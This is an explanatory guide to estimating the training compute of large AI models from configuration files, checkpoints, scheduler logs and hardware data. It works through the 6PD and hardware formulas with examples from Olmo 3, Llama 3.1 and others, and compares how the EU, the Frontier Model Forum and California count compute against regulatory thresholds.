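# Reconstructing the compute of a large AI training run from the records it leaves

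## What a training run is and how its compute is counted

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Many papers write "FLOPS" for both the number of operations and the speed, so readers have to work out the meaning from context.

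*EngGPT2* (2026) puts the training of a fairly small language model at 5.7×10^22 FLOP, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8×10^25. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. A developer near that threshold has to produce a figure, and others may have reason to doubt it. Because no single meter gives the total after the run is over, an investigator has to reconstruct it from the files and logs that remain, which requires some understanding of what a run consists of.

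### From launch to final checkpoint

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one training run in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Olmo 3 32B is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Olmo 3 32B processed 5.5 trillion tokens in this phase.

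The training software feeds in the text one batch at a time. For this model a batch was about 8 million tokens, or roughly a thousand sequences of 8,192 tokens each. The GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, first run a forward pass, which passes each sequence through the model's layers to predict every next token. They compare the predictions with the real text to measure the error. Then they run a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The GPUs combine these results and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. One such update from one batch is called a step. At 8 million tokens a step, 5.5 trillion tokens take nearly 690,000 steps. Each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second, so 1,024 of them took about four seconds per step.

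The GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can stop them all, and long runs stop often. Runs also stop because many clusters limit how long anyone may hold the machines. A scheduler, such as the widely used program Slurm, divides the cluster among jobs, each of which is a request to run a program on a certain number of machines for a certain time. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how these interruptions affected the training of Apertus, a Swiss open model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. That run lasted about three months, on up to 4,096 GPUs, and used over 6 million GPU-hours (the number of GPUs times the hours they were allocated or running, two figures that can differ a good deal). It ran as a chain of separate jobs. Slurm sent a warning shortly before each job's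 time ran out, the training program saved a checkpoint and quit, and the next job resumed from that checkpoint.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state from which training can resume. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps. They chose this interval using a standard formula that balances the time spent saving against the work likely to be lost in a failure. If a machine failed 200 steps after the last save, the next job had to repeat those 200 steps. The repeated steps used GPU time but are not included in the final step count.

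The useful unit for an investigator is the run segment, an uninterrupted stretch of training between a start or restart and the next stop. Jobs and segments don't correspond one to one, since a job can fail before it completes a single step. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report on a 504-GPU cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model, counts 224 multi-node training sessions in 73 days. These included 12 chains of automatic retries, totaling 73 attempts, and only a third of the chains ended with training resumed. Multiplying the number of sessions by a typical length would give a badly wrong estimate of training time on that cluster.

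Training also continues after pretraining. Olmo 3 32B went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material, which the team did in two parallel runs on 512 GPUs each before merging the results. The team then trained it on another 100 billion tokens to handle longer texts. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. For the fine-tuning on example answers, the team ran four candidates side by side for 36 hours, on 256 GPUs each. After the initial release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The compute total therefore depends on which model's final checkpoint is meant and on whether the rule for what to include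 covers the rival candidates.

### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate requires only the model's size and the number of tokens it processed. It works because nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication.

A layer stores its weights in a table of m rows and k columns. To process one token, the GPU multiplies that table by a list of k numbers and gets m numbers out. Each output takes k multiplications and k−1 additions, or about 2k operations, so the whole table takes about 2mk. Since the table holds mk weights, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

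In the backward pass, the layer receives an error signal of m numbers from the layer above, which the GPU uses in two operations. First, it multiplies the signal by the same table, with rows and columns swapped, to pass the error down to the layer below. This takes another 2mk FLOP. Second, it multiplies the signal by the layer's original input to find the adjustment for each weight, and adds that to a running total for the batch. This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2mk FLOP again. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues mention a case that confirms this split. When developers freeze a parameter, so that training no longer changes it, its FLOP count per token drops from six to four because the GPU skips the second operation.

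Two forward and four backward give six, and over the whole run:

C ≈ 6·P·D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Updating the weights at the end of each step adds a few operations per parameter, which is negligible compared with the 48 million per parameter that a batch of 8 million tokens requires.

The European Commission's annex works an example it calls Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

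6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP

D includes the tokens from every pass over the data. In another of the annex's examples, the model trained on 61 billion distinct tokens but went through them 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. An investigator who used the size of the dataset as D would get an estimate 164 times too low.

A second trap is that papers count operations differently, which can change a total by a factor of two. Chips perform a multiplication and the addition that follows as one fused instruction, and some papers count the pair as one operation. Chip makers count two, as does *Estimation*, the method page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The online guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* calls this the most common source of factor-of-two disagreements between papers, and it is the first thing to check when one total for a model is half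 another.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. In models that use only part of their network for each token, P has to mean the active part. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result of 3.8×10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based estimate ignores the model and asks what the chips could have done in the time:

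C = N·L·H·U

N is the number of GPUs or other accelerators. L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is one chip's peak throughput in FLOP/s for a given number format, taken from its datasheet. U is the average share of that peak that the run achieved.

H is the most reliable of the four, provided the investigator knows the number format. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and going from 16-bit to 8-bit typically doubles the peak. Real programs also never reach the peak. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested plain matrix multiplication, about the easiest work for a GPU, on three supercomputers and found that it reached 90%, 65% and 82% of the advertised peak. Training reaches a smaller share because the chips also wait for memory and for each other.

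Model H in the Commission's annex shows the formula at work. Its developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, which supplies N and L already multiplied together. The H100's peak is 989 TFLOP/s, or 989×10^12 FLOP/s, and the annex assumes U is 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6×10^23 FLOP

(The annex gives 6.5×10^23.) The 50% is an assumption and the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Over the wider range, the same GPU-hours yield between 2.6×10^23 and 7.9×10^23.

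The annex also calls U "GPU utilisation", but monitoring tools use that name for the share of time in which a GPU was running anything at all. A GPU can be busy all day while doing only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. Using a 100% reading from such a tool as U would double the compute estimate for Model H.

The number of GPUs, N, changes during most long runs, so the European Commission tells developers to apply the formula to each period separately and add up the results. Using the peak number for the whole run would overstate the compute. *EngGPT2* describes a phase that took about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, which would be over 10,000 GPU-hours if all 512 ran throughout, but it reports a total of roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. Either all 512 ran for only a small part of the time or one of the figures is wrong.

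L and U have to describe the same stretch of time. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, which is 977,000 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report a model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the useful arithmetic as a share of the peak, of 41%. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the H100's peak speed and this MFU gives 1.43×10^24 FLOP. The architecture formula, 6PD, gives 1.06×10^24, about a quarter less. The estimates differ mainly because the 41% corresponds to the run's quoted speed of 1,960 tokens a second per GPU, while the 44.5 days include crashes, restarts and slow spells. At the quoted speed, 5.5 trillion tokens take 780,000 GPU-hours, and the hardware estimate falls to 1.14×10^24. Most of the remaining 8% difference is probably arithmetic that 6PD leaves out.

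One can also set the two formulas equal and solve for U. *BYOD* (2026) did this for LLaDA, a language model whose developers had reported 130,000 GPU-hours, and got 23.9%, compared with the 40% it had assumed elsewhere. Any error in the other quantities affects a value of U found this way, so *BYOD* rightly treats it as a diagnostic, not a measurement.

Specialists disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can, because outsiders usually have to guess U. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works with any training technique and does not require developers to reveal their model's design. Someone with access to the records should use both methods, because they draw on largely different records.

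### Which record supplies which symbol

| Record | Who normally holds it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Developer's training team | P; tokens per step, for D |
| Checkpoints | Developer, on cluster or cloud storage | P; last step reached, for D |
| Experiment tracker (a database of settings and metrics logged during training) | Developer, or the company hosting the tracker | Steps over time, for D; speed, which with P and H gives U |
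| Scheduler accounting | Cluster operator | N and L for each job |
| Node logs | Cluster operator | Corrections to N and L for failures and stops |
| Utilisation metrics | Cluster operator | Evidence for U |
| Hardware inventory and datasheets | Cluster operator; chip maker | H, once the number format is known |

The operator may be the developer itself, a cloud company or a public computing centre. For Apertus, the model's developers wrote the launch scripts, which held the batch sizes and checkpoint settings, while the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre ran the machines and the scheduler. Using both formulas would require files from both. A contract or reservation does not supply N either. The reservation for the successor model, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), grew from about 150 machines to 600 and also covered other project work, while the larger of the two production runs used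 512.

Records are enough to calculate a run's compute when they determine every variable in at least one formula, to within a stated error, for every phase the total must include. Records can meet the precision requirement without covering every phase, and vice versa. Lablup had 73 days of operational logs but only 55 days of time-series metrics, so at least 18 days of logs had no matching metrics, and greater precision on other days can't replace the missing metrics.

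Both formulas are products, so relative errors compound. Suppose the scheduler's records fix the GPU-hours to within 5% and metrics fix U to within 20%. In the worst case, the true compute is 26% above the estimate (1.05 × 1.20 = 1.26), just inside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers. Now suppose the investigator has no metrics and takes 40% for U, the middle of Epoch AI's 30–50% range. U could then be off by a quarter, and with the same 5% error in the GPU-hours, the worst case is 31%, just outside the margin.

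## What the total must include and how accurate it must be

An investigator has to decide which work counts toward the total before looking for records, because that decision determines which records are needed. Pretraining records are usually in one place, but an abandoned version of the model may have run on another cluster, and a different team may have generated some of the training text months earlier. The investigator can mostly ignore the records of that other work unless the total has to include it, in which case even a perfect reconstruction of the main run would be too low.

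The choice of what to include mattered less a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data (training text that a model generates), distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the training compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came after pretraining.

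### The European Commission's rule

The AI Act applies its 10^25 FLOP threshold to "cumulative" compute, and an explanatory passage in the Act gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says more generally that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

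The rule covers more than the main run. Unless the synthetic data is public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the samples the developer rejected. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to pick the 10. If a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts training from an existing model's weights, the compute that trained those earlier models counts too.

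Developers may leave out:

- Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), because they only diagnose the model.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments, if they helped the model only through what people learned from them.
- The generation of synthetic data that is public, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public text.
- The training of the "parent" model in distillation.
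- The training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.
- Recomputed activations. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. To save memory, many developers discard them and calculate them a second time.

Recomputation matters most to an investigator who works from the hardware, because the chips' counters include the extra operations. Recomputing every layer amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the count from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. The investigator then has to subtract a quarter of the counted total.

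The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so an investigator should not discount low-precision operations. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit.

The guidelines also define a narrower count for models without systemic risk, which includes only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This count matters for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties even when their models are far below 10^25 FLOP. One model can therefore have two correct totals, so an investigator who receives a figure has to ask which one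 it is.

The European Commission's web page still had the July 2025 text of the guidelines in late August 2026. The Commission has promised to review them as practice and technology change, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on these details.

### The 30% margin

Developers may use any method of estimation as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because a developer may have to estimate before training ends, since the Act requires notification within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. An investigator should ask for that document first, because under a "best judgement" standard much of any dispute will be about whether the assumptions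 were reasonable when the developer made them.

The margin of error does not change the threshold. Suppose a developer reports 8×10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 1.04×10^25. The report is accurate enough by the Commission's standard, but the model is still over the threshold. If reported figures are accurate only to within 30%, a model reported at between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 FLOP could be on either side. Determining which side it is on takes better records than the guidelines ask developers to use.

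### Narrower rules

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers less. Its rules on number formats and recomputation match the Commission's. It leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Developers may also use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the small operations between layers. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the Forum wants developers to report only the best one about every six months, because assessing each variant would cost a lot and reveal little. The brief has no rule for synthetic data, which is a serious gap in 2026.

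In their report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues count a computation toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The second question exists because of systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP of search, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search because the moves were of little use to any other model. They leave out synthetic text that any model could train on, because it can pass between developers just as human writing does, and because auditors can hardly tell which text is synthetic or which model wrote it. They concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as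 something to count, which makes their position hard to defend as a reading of the Act, even if it has practical merits.

They would also spare developers from tracking small items. If the techniques a developer has not reported separately together use less than 20% of the total, the developer would only have to certify that. The 20% threshold is based on measurement noise. Across 23 models, hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the report recommends calculating both and taking their geometric mean, which lies within a factor of about 1.18 of each. Its annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but for a gap of 1.4 the two means differ by only about 1%. On this view, anything smaller than the noise isn't worth a regulator's time, though the regulator could still ask about a technique that looked risky.

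This allowance can use up most of the Commission's margin. If a developer leaves out 20% of the total, the true figure is 25% above the reported one, and a 4% error in measuring the rest uses up the remaining margin. The amount a developer can leave out also grows with the run. At 5×10^25 FLOP, 20% is 10^25, equal to the AI Act's whole threshold.

The two EU documents differ most on combined models. If a developer builds one model out of ten, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would count the compute for all ten, or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining models tends to add much less capability than the sum suggests. They admit that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models, and say regulators should reconsider the approach if that happens.

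### Counting everything upstream

Some academics want a much broader rule that counts all compute used to develop the released model, including discarded branches. The main argument for it is that it would make evasion harder. Developers decide which of their runs were "exploratory", so a rule that excludes such runs gives them a reason to overuse the label. The broad rule also fits how teams work, since a team that trains four candidates and releases the best has benefited from the other three.

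The Commission already applies that reasoning to synthetic data, where 90 rejected samples count because the developer needed them to choose 10. There is no obvious reason to treat three rejected models differently. The Commission would presumably answer that a rejected model teaches people something and leaves nothing in the weights, but the same is true of a rejected sample. The better argument against the broad rule is the practical one that research never stops at a large developer, so somebody would have to decide how much of two years of experiments belongs to one model. Erben and colleagues treat such experiments as contributing to the field in general.

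How much discarded models add to the total depends on the developer. If Olmo 3's team discarded three of its four fine-tuning candidates, those three took about 28,000 GPU-hours, under 3% of what pretraining used. If a company trains two full-size models and releases one, counting the other would double its total.

The investigator should check whether the final run started from a checkpoint of a branch that the developer calls discarded. If it did, the Commission counts the compute used to produce that checkpoint.

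### California's threshold

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point. Erben and colleagues recommend the same threshold for the EU because they think the current one, 10^25, covers too many older models.

Under California's SB 53, the total must include the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the threshold as cumulative in *California's SB 53*. An earlier bill that never became law, SB 1047, treated fine-tuning separately. According to the California Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations. Under SB 53, smaller material modifications also count toward the total, so a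 developer near 10^26 operations needs to keep a running total for as long as it keeps changing the model.

SB 53's duties fall on a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company that downloads someone else's 10^26 model and lightly fine-tunes it therefore seems to fall outside the law. The law sets no margin of error and has no rules for synthetic data or discarded branches. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

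### One run under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, fine-tuning included. The architecture formula, 6PD, gives 7.2×10^24 FLOP. The developer had earlier used 2.1×10^24 to train another version on 3.5 trillion tokens, then abandoned that version. It also used a public model with 400 billion parameters to write 4 trillion tokens of text, put the best trillion into its private training set and discarded the rest. Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this took 3.2×10^24. Running the new model on 500 billion tokens of evaluations took another 10^23.

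| Rule | What counts | Total at release (FLOP) | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Final run and all generated text | 1.04×10^25 | Configuration files and last checkpoint; logs of all the text generated, including rejected text |
| Erben and colleagues | Final run | 7.2×10^24 | Configuration files and last checkpoint; GPU-hours and utilisation for the second estimate |
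| Frontier Model Forum | Final run; no rule for generated text | 7.2×10^24 | Configuration files and last checkpoint |
| Everything upstream | Final run, all generated text and abandoned version | 1.25×10^25 | All the Commission's records, plus job records and checkpoints for earlier versions |
| California Legislature | Final run and later modifications; no rule for generated text | 7.2×10^24 | Configuration files and last checkpoint, plus the same for every later modification |

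None of the rules counts the evaluations, and the model is far below California's threshold under all of them. Whether it crosses the EU's threshold depends on the compute counted for the generated text, and so on logs from outside the training run. If those logs survive only for the trillion tokens that the developer kept, the investigator would count 0.8×10^24 for the text, for a total of 8.0×10^24. The true total is exactly 30% higher, so the estimate would be just within the Commission's margin but would wrongly put the model below the threshold.

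Publishing the trillion tokens would also change the answer, because the Commission exempts compute used to generate public data. The total would drop to 9.6×10^24 even if the rejected text still counted, though the model and its training would be the same. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the data was public as well as how much of it there was.

An investigator may need an item's records even to exclude it from the total. The architecture-based estimate starts from the final run's tokens, so it leaves out the abandoned version and the evaluations. A hardware-based estimate that starts from the whole project's GPU-hours includes both, and removing them requires job records that show what each job was for.

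## Configuration files, checkpoints and token counts

In 6PD, the parameter count P is easier to recover than the token count D, because an investigator can calculate P from a small text file that comes with almost every open model. D depends on how long the team trained, and the files that show this are often the first ones teams delete.

### The parameter count

A model's configuration file describes its shape. In the format used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains the Transformers software library, the file is called config.json. For Llama 3.1 405B, these fields matter:

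| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| hidden_size | Width: how many numbers represent a token between layers | 16,384 |
| num_hidden_layers | Number of layers | 126 |
| num_attention_heads | Number of parallel attention units per layer | 128 |
| num_key_value_heads | Number of sets of keys and values that those units share | 8 |
| intermediate_size | Inner width of the feed-forward block | 53,248 |
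| vocab_size | Number of distinct tokens | 128,256 |
| tie_word_embeddings | Whether input and output share one vocabulary table | false |
| max_position_embeddings | Longest text the model accepts, in tokens | 131,072 |

Each layer has an attention block, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block computes queries, keys and values for every token, compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens, and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. The tables that produce the queries and the block's output are each 16,384 × 16,384. The tables for keys and values are 16,384 × 1,024, because each token has eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. Together the four tables hold 570 million weights. The feed-forward block has three tables of 16,384 × 53,248, which together hold 2.62 billion.

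The 126 layers therefore hold about 401.6 billion weights. Two vocabulary tables, one that converts tokens into numbers and one that converts numbers back into predictions, add 2.1 billion each. The total is 405.8 billion, which matches the model's name.

A matching parameter count doesn't prove that the investigator has read the design correctly. Epoch AI's worked example for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gets 210 million parameters against a reported 213 million. But the example gives each attention head 64 numbers as input, when each head reads all 1,024, and it counts three vocabulary tables when the model uses one shared table. These errors cancel out in the parameter count but not in the FLOP count, because looking up a token in an input table takes no arithmetic. With both errors fixed, a forward pass takes over a third more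 FLOP than the example gives.

For the same reason, P should exclude the input table when the model has a separate output table. In Llama 3.1 405B this removes only 0.5% of the parameters. If one table serves as both input and output, it stays in P, because the model multiplies by it to make predictions.

A mixture-of-experts layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For a model with such layers, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* notes that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Its configuration file lists 256 experts per layer (n_routed_experts), eight of them used per token (num_experts_per_tok), and one more that every token uses (n_shared_experts). Each expert has three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 weights,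 44 million in total. A layer therefore stores 11.3 billion weights in its experts and uses 0.4 billion of them per token. Across the 58 mixture-of-experts layers, the experts account for about 656 billion stored parameters and 23 billion active ones.

Using 671 billion for P would overstate the compute by a factor of 18. The mistake would not be detectable from the weights alone, which show how many experts exist but not how many each token uses. Field names also vary between models. For example, some configuration files have num_local_experts where DeepSeek's has n_routed_experts.

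The last field in the table, max_position_embeddings, gives the longest text the model accepts, which is not necessarily the sequence length used in training. Llama 3.1 accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens, but according to Erben and colleagues, only about 5% of its training used texts that long, and the rest used examples of about 8,000 tokens. The training sequence length and batch size are in the training configuration or launch script, a separate file that developers publish much less often.

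### The token count

The best record of D is a counter that the training software increases at every step. *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*, from the Allen Institute's OLMo-core training library, defines one called global_train_tokens_seen. Transformers has an equivalent, num_input_tokens_seen. According to Hugging Face's *Callbacks*, it stays at zero unless the team switched on token tracking, so a zero there means the tokens were not counted.

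Without a token counter, the investigator has to calculate the token count by multiplying the number of steps by the number of sequences per step, called the global batch, and the number of tokens per sequence. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so teams spread each copy of it over several, and only separate copies process different text. GPUs also work through a batch in small pieces, called micro-batches, and combine the results before updating the weights. The global batch is the micro-batch size times the number of micro-batches each copy processes per step times the number of copies.

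Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, an article about a 176-billion-parameter open model, gives an example that multiplies 8 sequences per micro-batch by 32 micro-batches per step and 4 copies of the model to get 1,024 sequences per step. If each copy occupied 32 GPUs, the job would use 128. An investigator who multiplied by the number of GPUs instead of copies would get 32,768 sequences and overstate D by a factor of 32. Hugging Face's *Trainer* gives the same formula and calculates the number of copies by dividing the number of GPUs by the number that share each copy.

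Teams change the batch size and sequence length during long runs, so the investigator has to do the multiplication separately for each setting and add the results. Suppose a run had three settings:

| Steps | Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.84 trillion |
| 200,001–500,000 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2.52 trillion |
| 500,001–520,000 | 256 | 32,768 | 0.17 trillion |

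The total is 3.52 trillion tokens. If only the last configuration file survived, the investigator would probably apply its 8.4 million tokens per step to all 520,000 steps and get 4.36 trillion, which is 24% too high. Rounding can also cause errors. A step of 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens is 8,388,608 tokens, and rounding this to 8 million undercounts the tokens by nearly 5%.

Configuration files also record what the team planned, which may differ from what it did. Hugging Face's trainer state, a file of counters that the training program saves with each checkpoint, records both the number of steps planned (max_steps) and the number completed (global_step). If the team planned 600,000 steps and stopped at 520,000, using max_steps would overstate D by 15%.

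Dataset size is a worse substitute. The European Commission's example model went through its data 164 times, so using the dataset size gives 9.5×10^20 FLOP instead of about 1.5×10^23. The lower figure is less than a hundredth of the Commission's 10^23 threshold, which the model exceeds. Dataset size can also overstate compute, because a team may stop training before it has used all its data. The epoch field in the trainer state helps in both cases. It records the number of passes over the data as a decimal, so 0.62 means that the model had processed 62% of the dataset.

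An investigator also cannot infer D from P with a rule of thumb, because the ratio varies too much between models. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 870 per parameter, while one with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion, or 60,000 per parameter.

Even an accurate step counter covers only the steps that led to the checkpoint. It returns to the saved value at each restart, so it counts repeated steps only once. If training goes wrong and the team abandons 20,000 steps to restart from an older checkpoint, the counter omits those steps too. Finding the missing steps requires logs from outside the checkpoint.

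Counters may also reset to zero when a new phase begins, so the last checkpoint of a fine-tuned model may show a few thousand fine-tuning steps and none from pretraining. For a model like Olmo 3 32B, an investigator needs at least one set of counters for each phase, and two for midtraining, because the team merged the results of two parallel runs.

### Which files hold what, and which survive

| File | What it holds | What an investigator can get from it | What is missing |
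|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only release | Final weights and configuration file | P | Steps, batch size and tokens |
| Full checkpoint | Weights, the optimizer's state and usually the trainer's counters | P and the steps completed | Repeated steps and abandoned branches |
| Trainer state file | Steps completed and planned, epoch, logs and sometimes tokens | Steps, and D if the team tracked tokens | The model's shape and, usually, the global batch and sequence length |

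Public releases are normally weights-only. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the Transformers function save_pretrained saves only the model and its configuration file.

A full checkpoint also contains the state of the optimizer, the procedure that uses each batch's results to update the weights. This gives the investigator a second step counter. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages for each parameter and corrects them using the number of updates so far, so it has to save that number. PyTorch, the framework used for most AI training, stores it in a field called step. The optimizer's counter can be lower than the trainer's for innocent reasons. Some software skips an update when a calculation overflows, although the GPUs have already processed that batch. The optimizer's counter also restarts at zero if the team resumes training with a fresh optimizer.

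Full checkpoints are much larger than the weights alone. Hugging Face reports that each full checkpoint of BLOOM took 2.3 TB, while the weights in a 16-bit format took 329 GB. For each parameter, the full checkpoint stores the 16-bit weight (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy of it (4 bytes) and Adam's two running averages (4 bytes each). That makes 14 bytes, seven times the size of the 16-bit weight alone.

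This arithmetic also gives a quick check on P. File systems often count a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, about 1.07 billion. With that unit, dividing BLOOM's 329 GB by 2 bytes per parameter gives 177 billion parameters. Counting a gigabyte as 1 billion bytes gives 165 billion, which looks 6% too low.

A team that saved a checkpoint of BLOOM's size every 250 steps, the Apertus team's interval, would produce 920 TB in 100,000 steps. It would need only the newest few full checkpoints to recover from a failure. Older ones are useful mainly for their weights, which show how the model developed, so teams have a strong reason to delete old optimizer states and keep the weights. The Transformers library can delete old checkpoints automatically through its `save_total_limit` setting.

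Deleting a whole checkpoint folder also deletes its trainer state file, which is tiny compared with the rest of the folder and far more useful for estimating compute. An investigator who can make only one early preservation request should ask for the trainer state files and training configurations. Each state file includes the log history from the start of its phase, so the last one from each phase covers most of what the earlier ones contain.

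### Corrections to 6PD

The largest correction for most language models comes from attention. Multiplying a token by the weight tables takes the same work whatever the length of the text, but comparing it with earlier tokens takes more work as the text grows. On average a token in a sequence of T tokens has T/2 earlier tokens to compare with. For a layer of width d, these comparisons and the adding-up of values take about 6·T·d FLOP per token over the forward and backward passes. A typical layer has about 12d² weights, which cost 72d² FLOP. Attention therefore adds a share of roughly

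T / (12·d)

to the result of 6PD. For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, this is 4% at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072. Weighting these by 95% and 5% of the training gives 7.3%, and subtracting the input table brings the correction to 6.8%. That accounts for the gap between the formula's total for this model and Erben and colleagues' detailed count.

Some software counts attention from each token to all T tokens, including the later ones that a language model masks out. This doubles the attention term and raises the correction for the same training run to about 14%. Two analysts can therefore get different totals without either making a mistake, so they should state which convention they use.

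The share depends on width, so small models trained on long texts need the largest corrections. A model with a width of 1,024 trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens needs 67% more compute than 6PD gives, far outside the Commission's 30% margin. A footnote in the Commission's annex is meant to warn about this. It treats a model as large enough for the formula if its number of parameters is significantly larger than a twelfth of its context length. That test is almost useless as worded, because a model with 600 million parameters would pass it even with a context of a billion tokens. The test should compare context length with width.

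The formula for the attention share assumes that attention spans the whole sequence. Teams often pack several documents into one sequence and stop tokens from attending to other documents. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils*, the documentation for FLOP-counting code in one of its training tools, warns that treating such a pack as a single sequence greatly overstates attention compute. If a pack of 8,192 tokens holds eight documents of 1,024 tokens each, attention takes an eighth of the compute calculated from the pack's full length. Some newer models also replace attention in some layers with methods whose compute per token doesn't grow with sequence length. NVIDIA keeps separate FLOP formulas for different model families, including one for Qwen3.5, which mixes the two kinds of layer.

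Padding affects D. When sequences in a batch have different lengths, the software may fill the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which the GPUs process like any others. Pretraining teams mostly avoid this waste by packing several texts into each sequence, but in fine-tuning it can be large. If answers average 500 tokens and the software pads them to 2,000, three-quarters of the processed tokens are padding, and counting only the real text gives a D one-quarter of steps × batch × length. NVIDIA's code uses the padded count for everything except attention. The Commission's annex does not mention padding, so an investigator should report both figures when they differ substantially.

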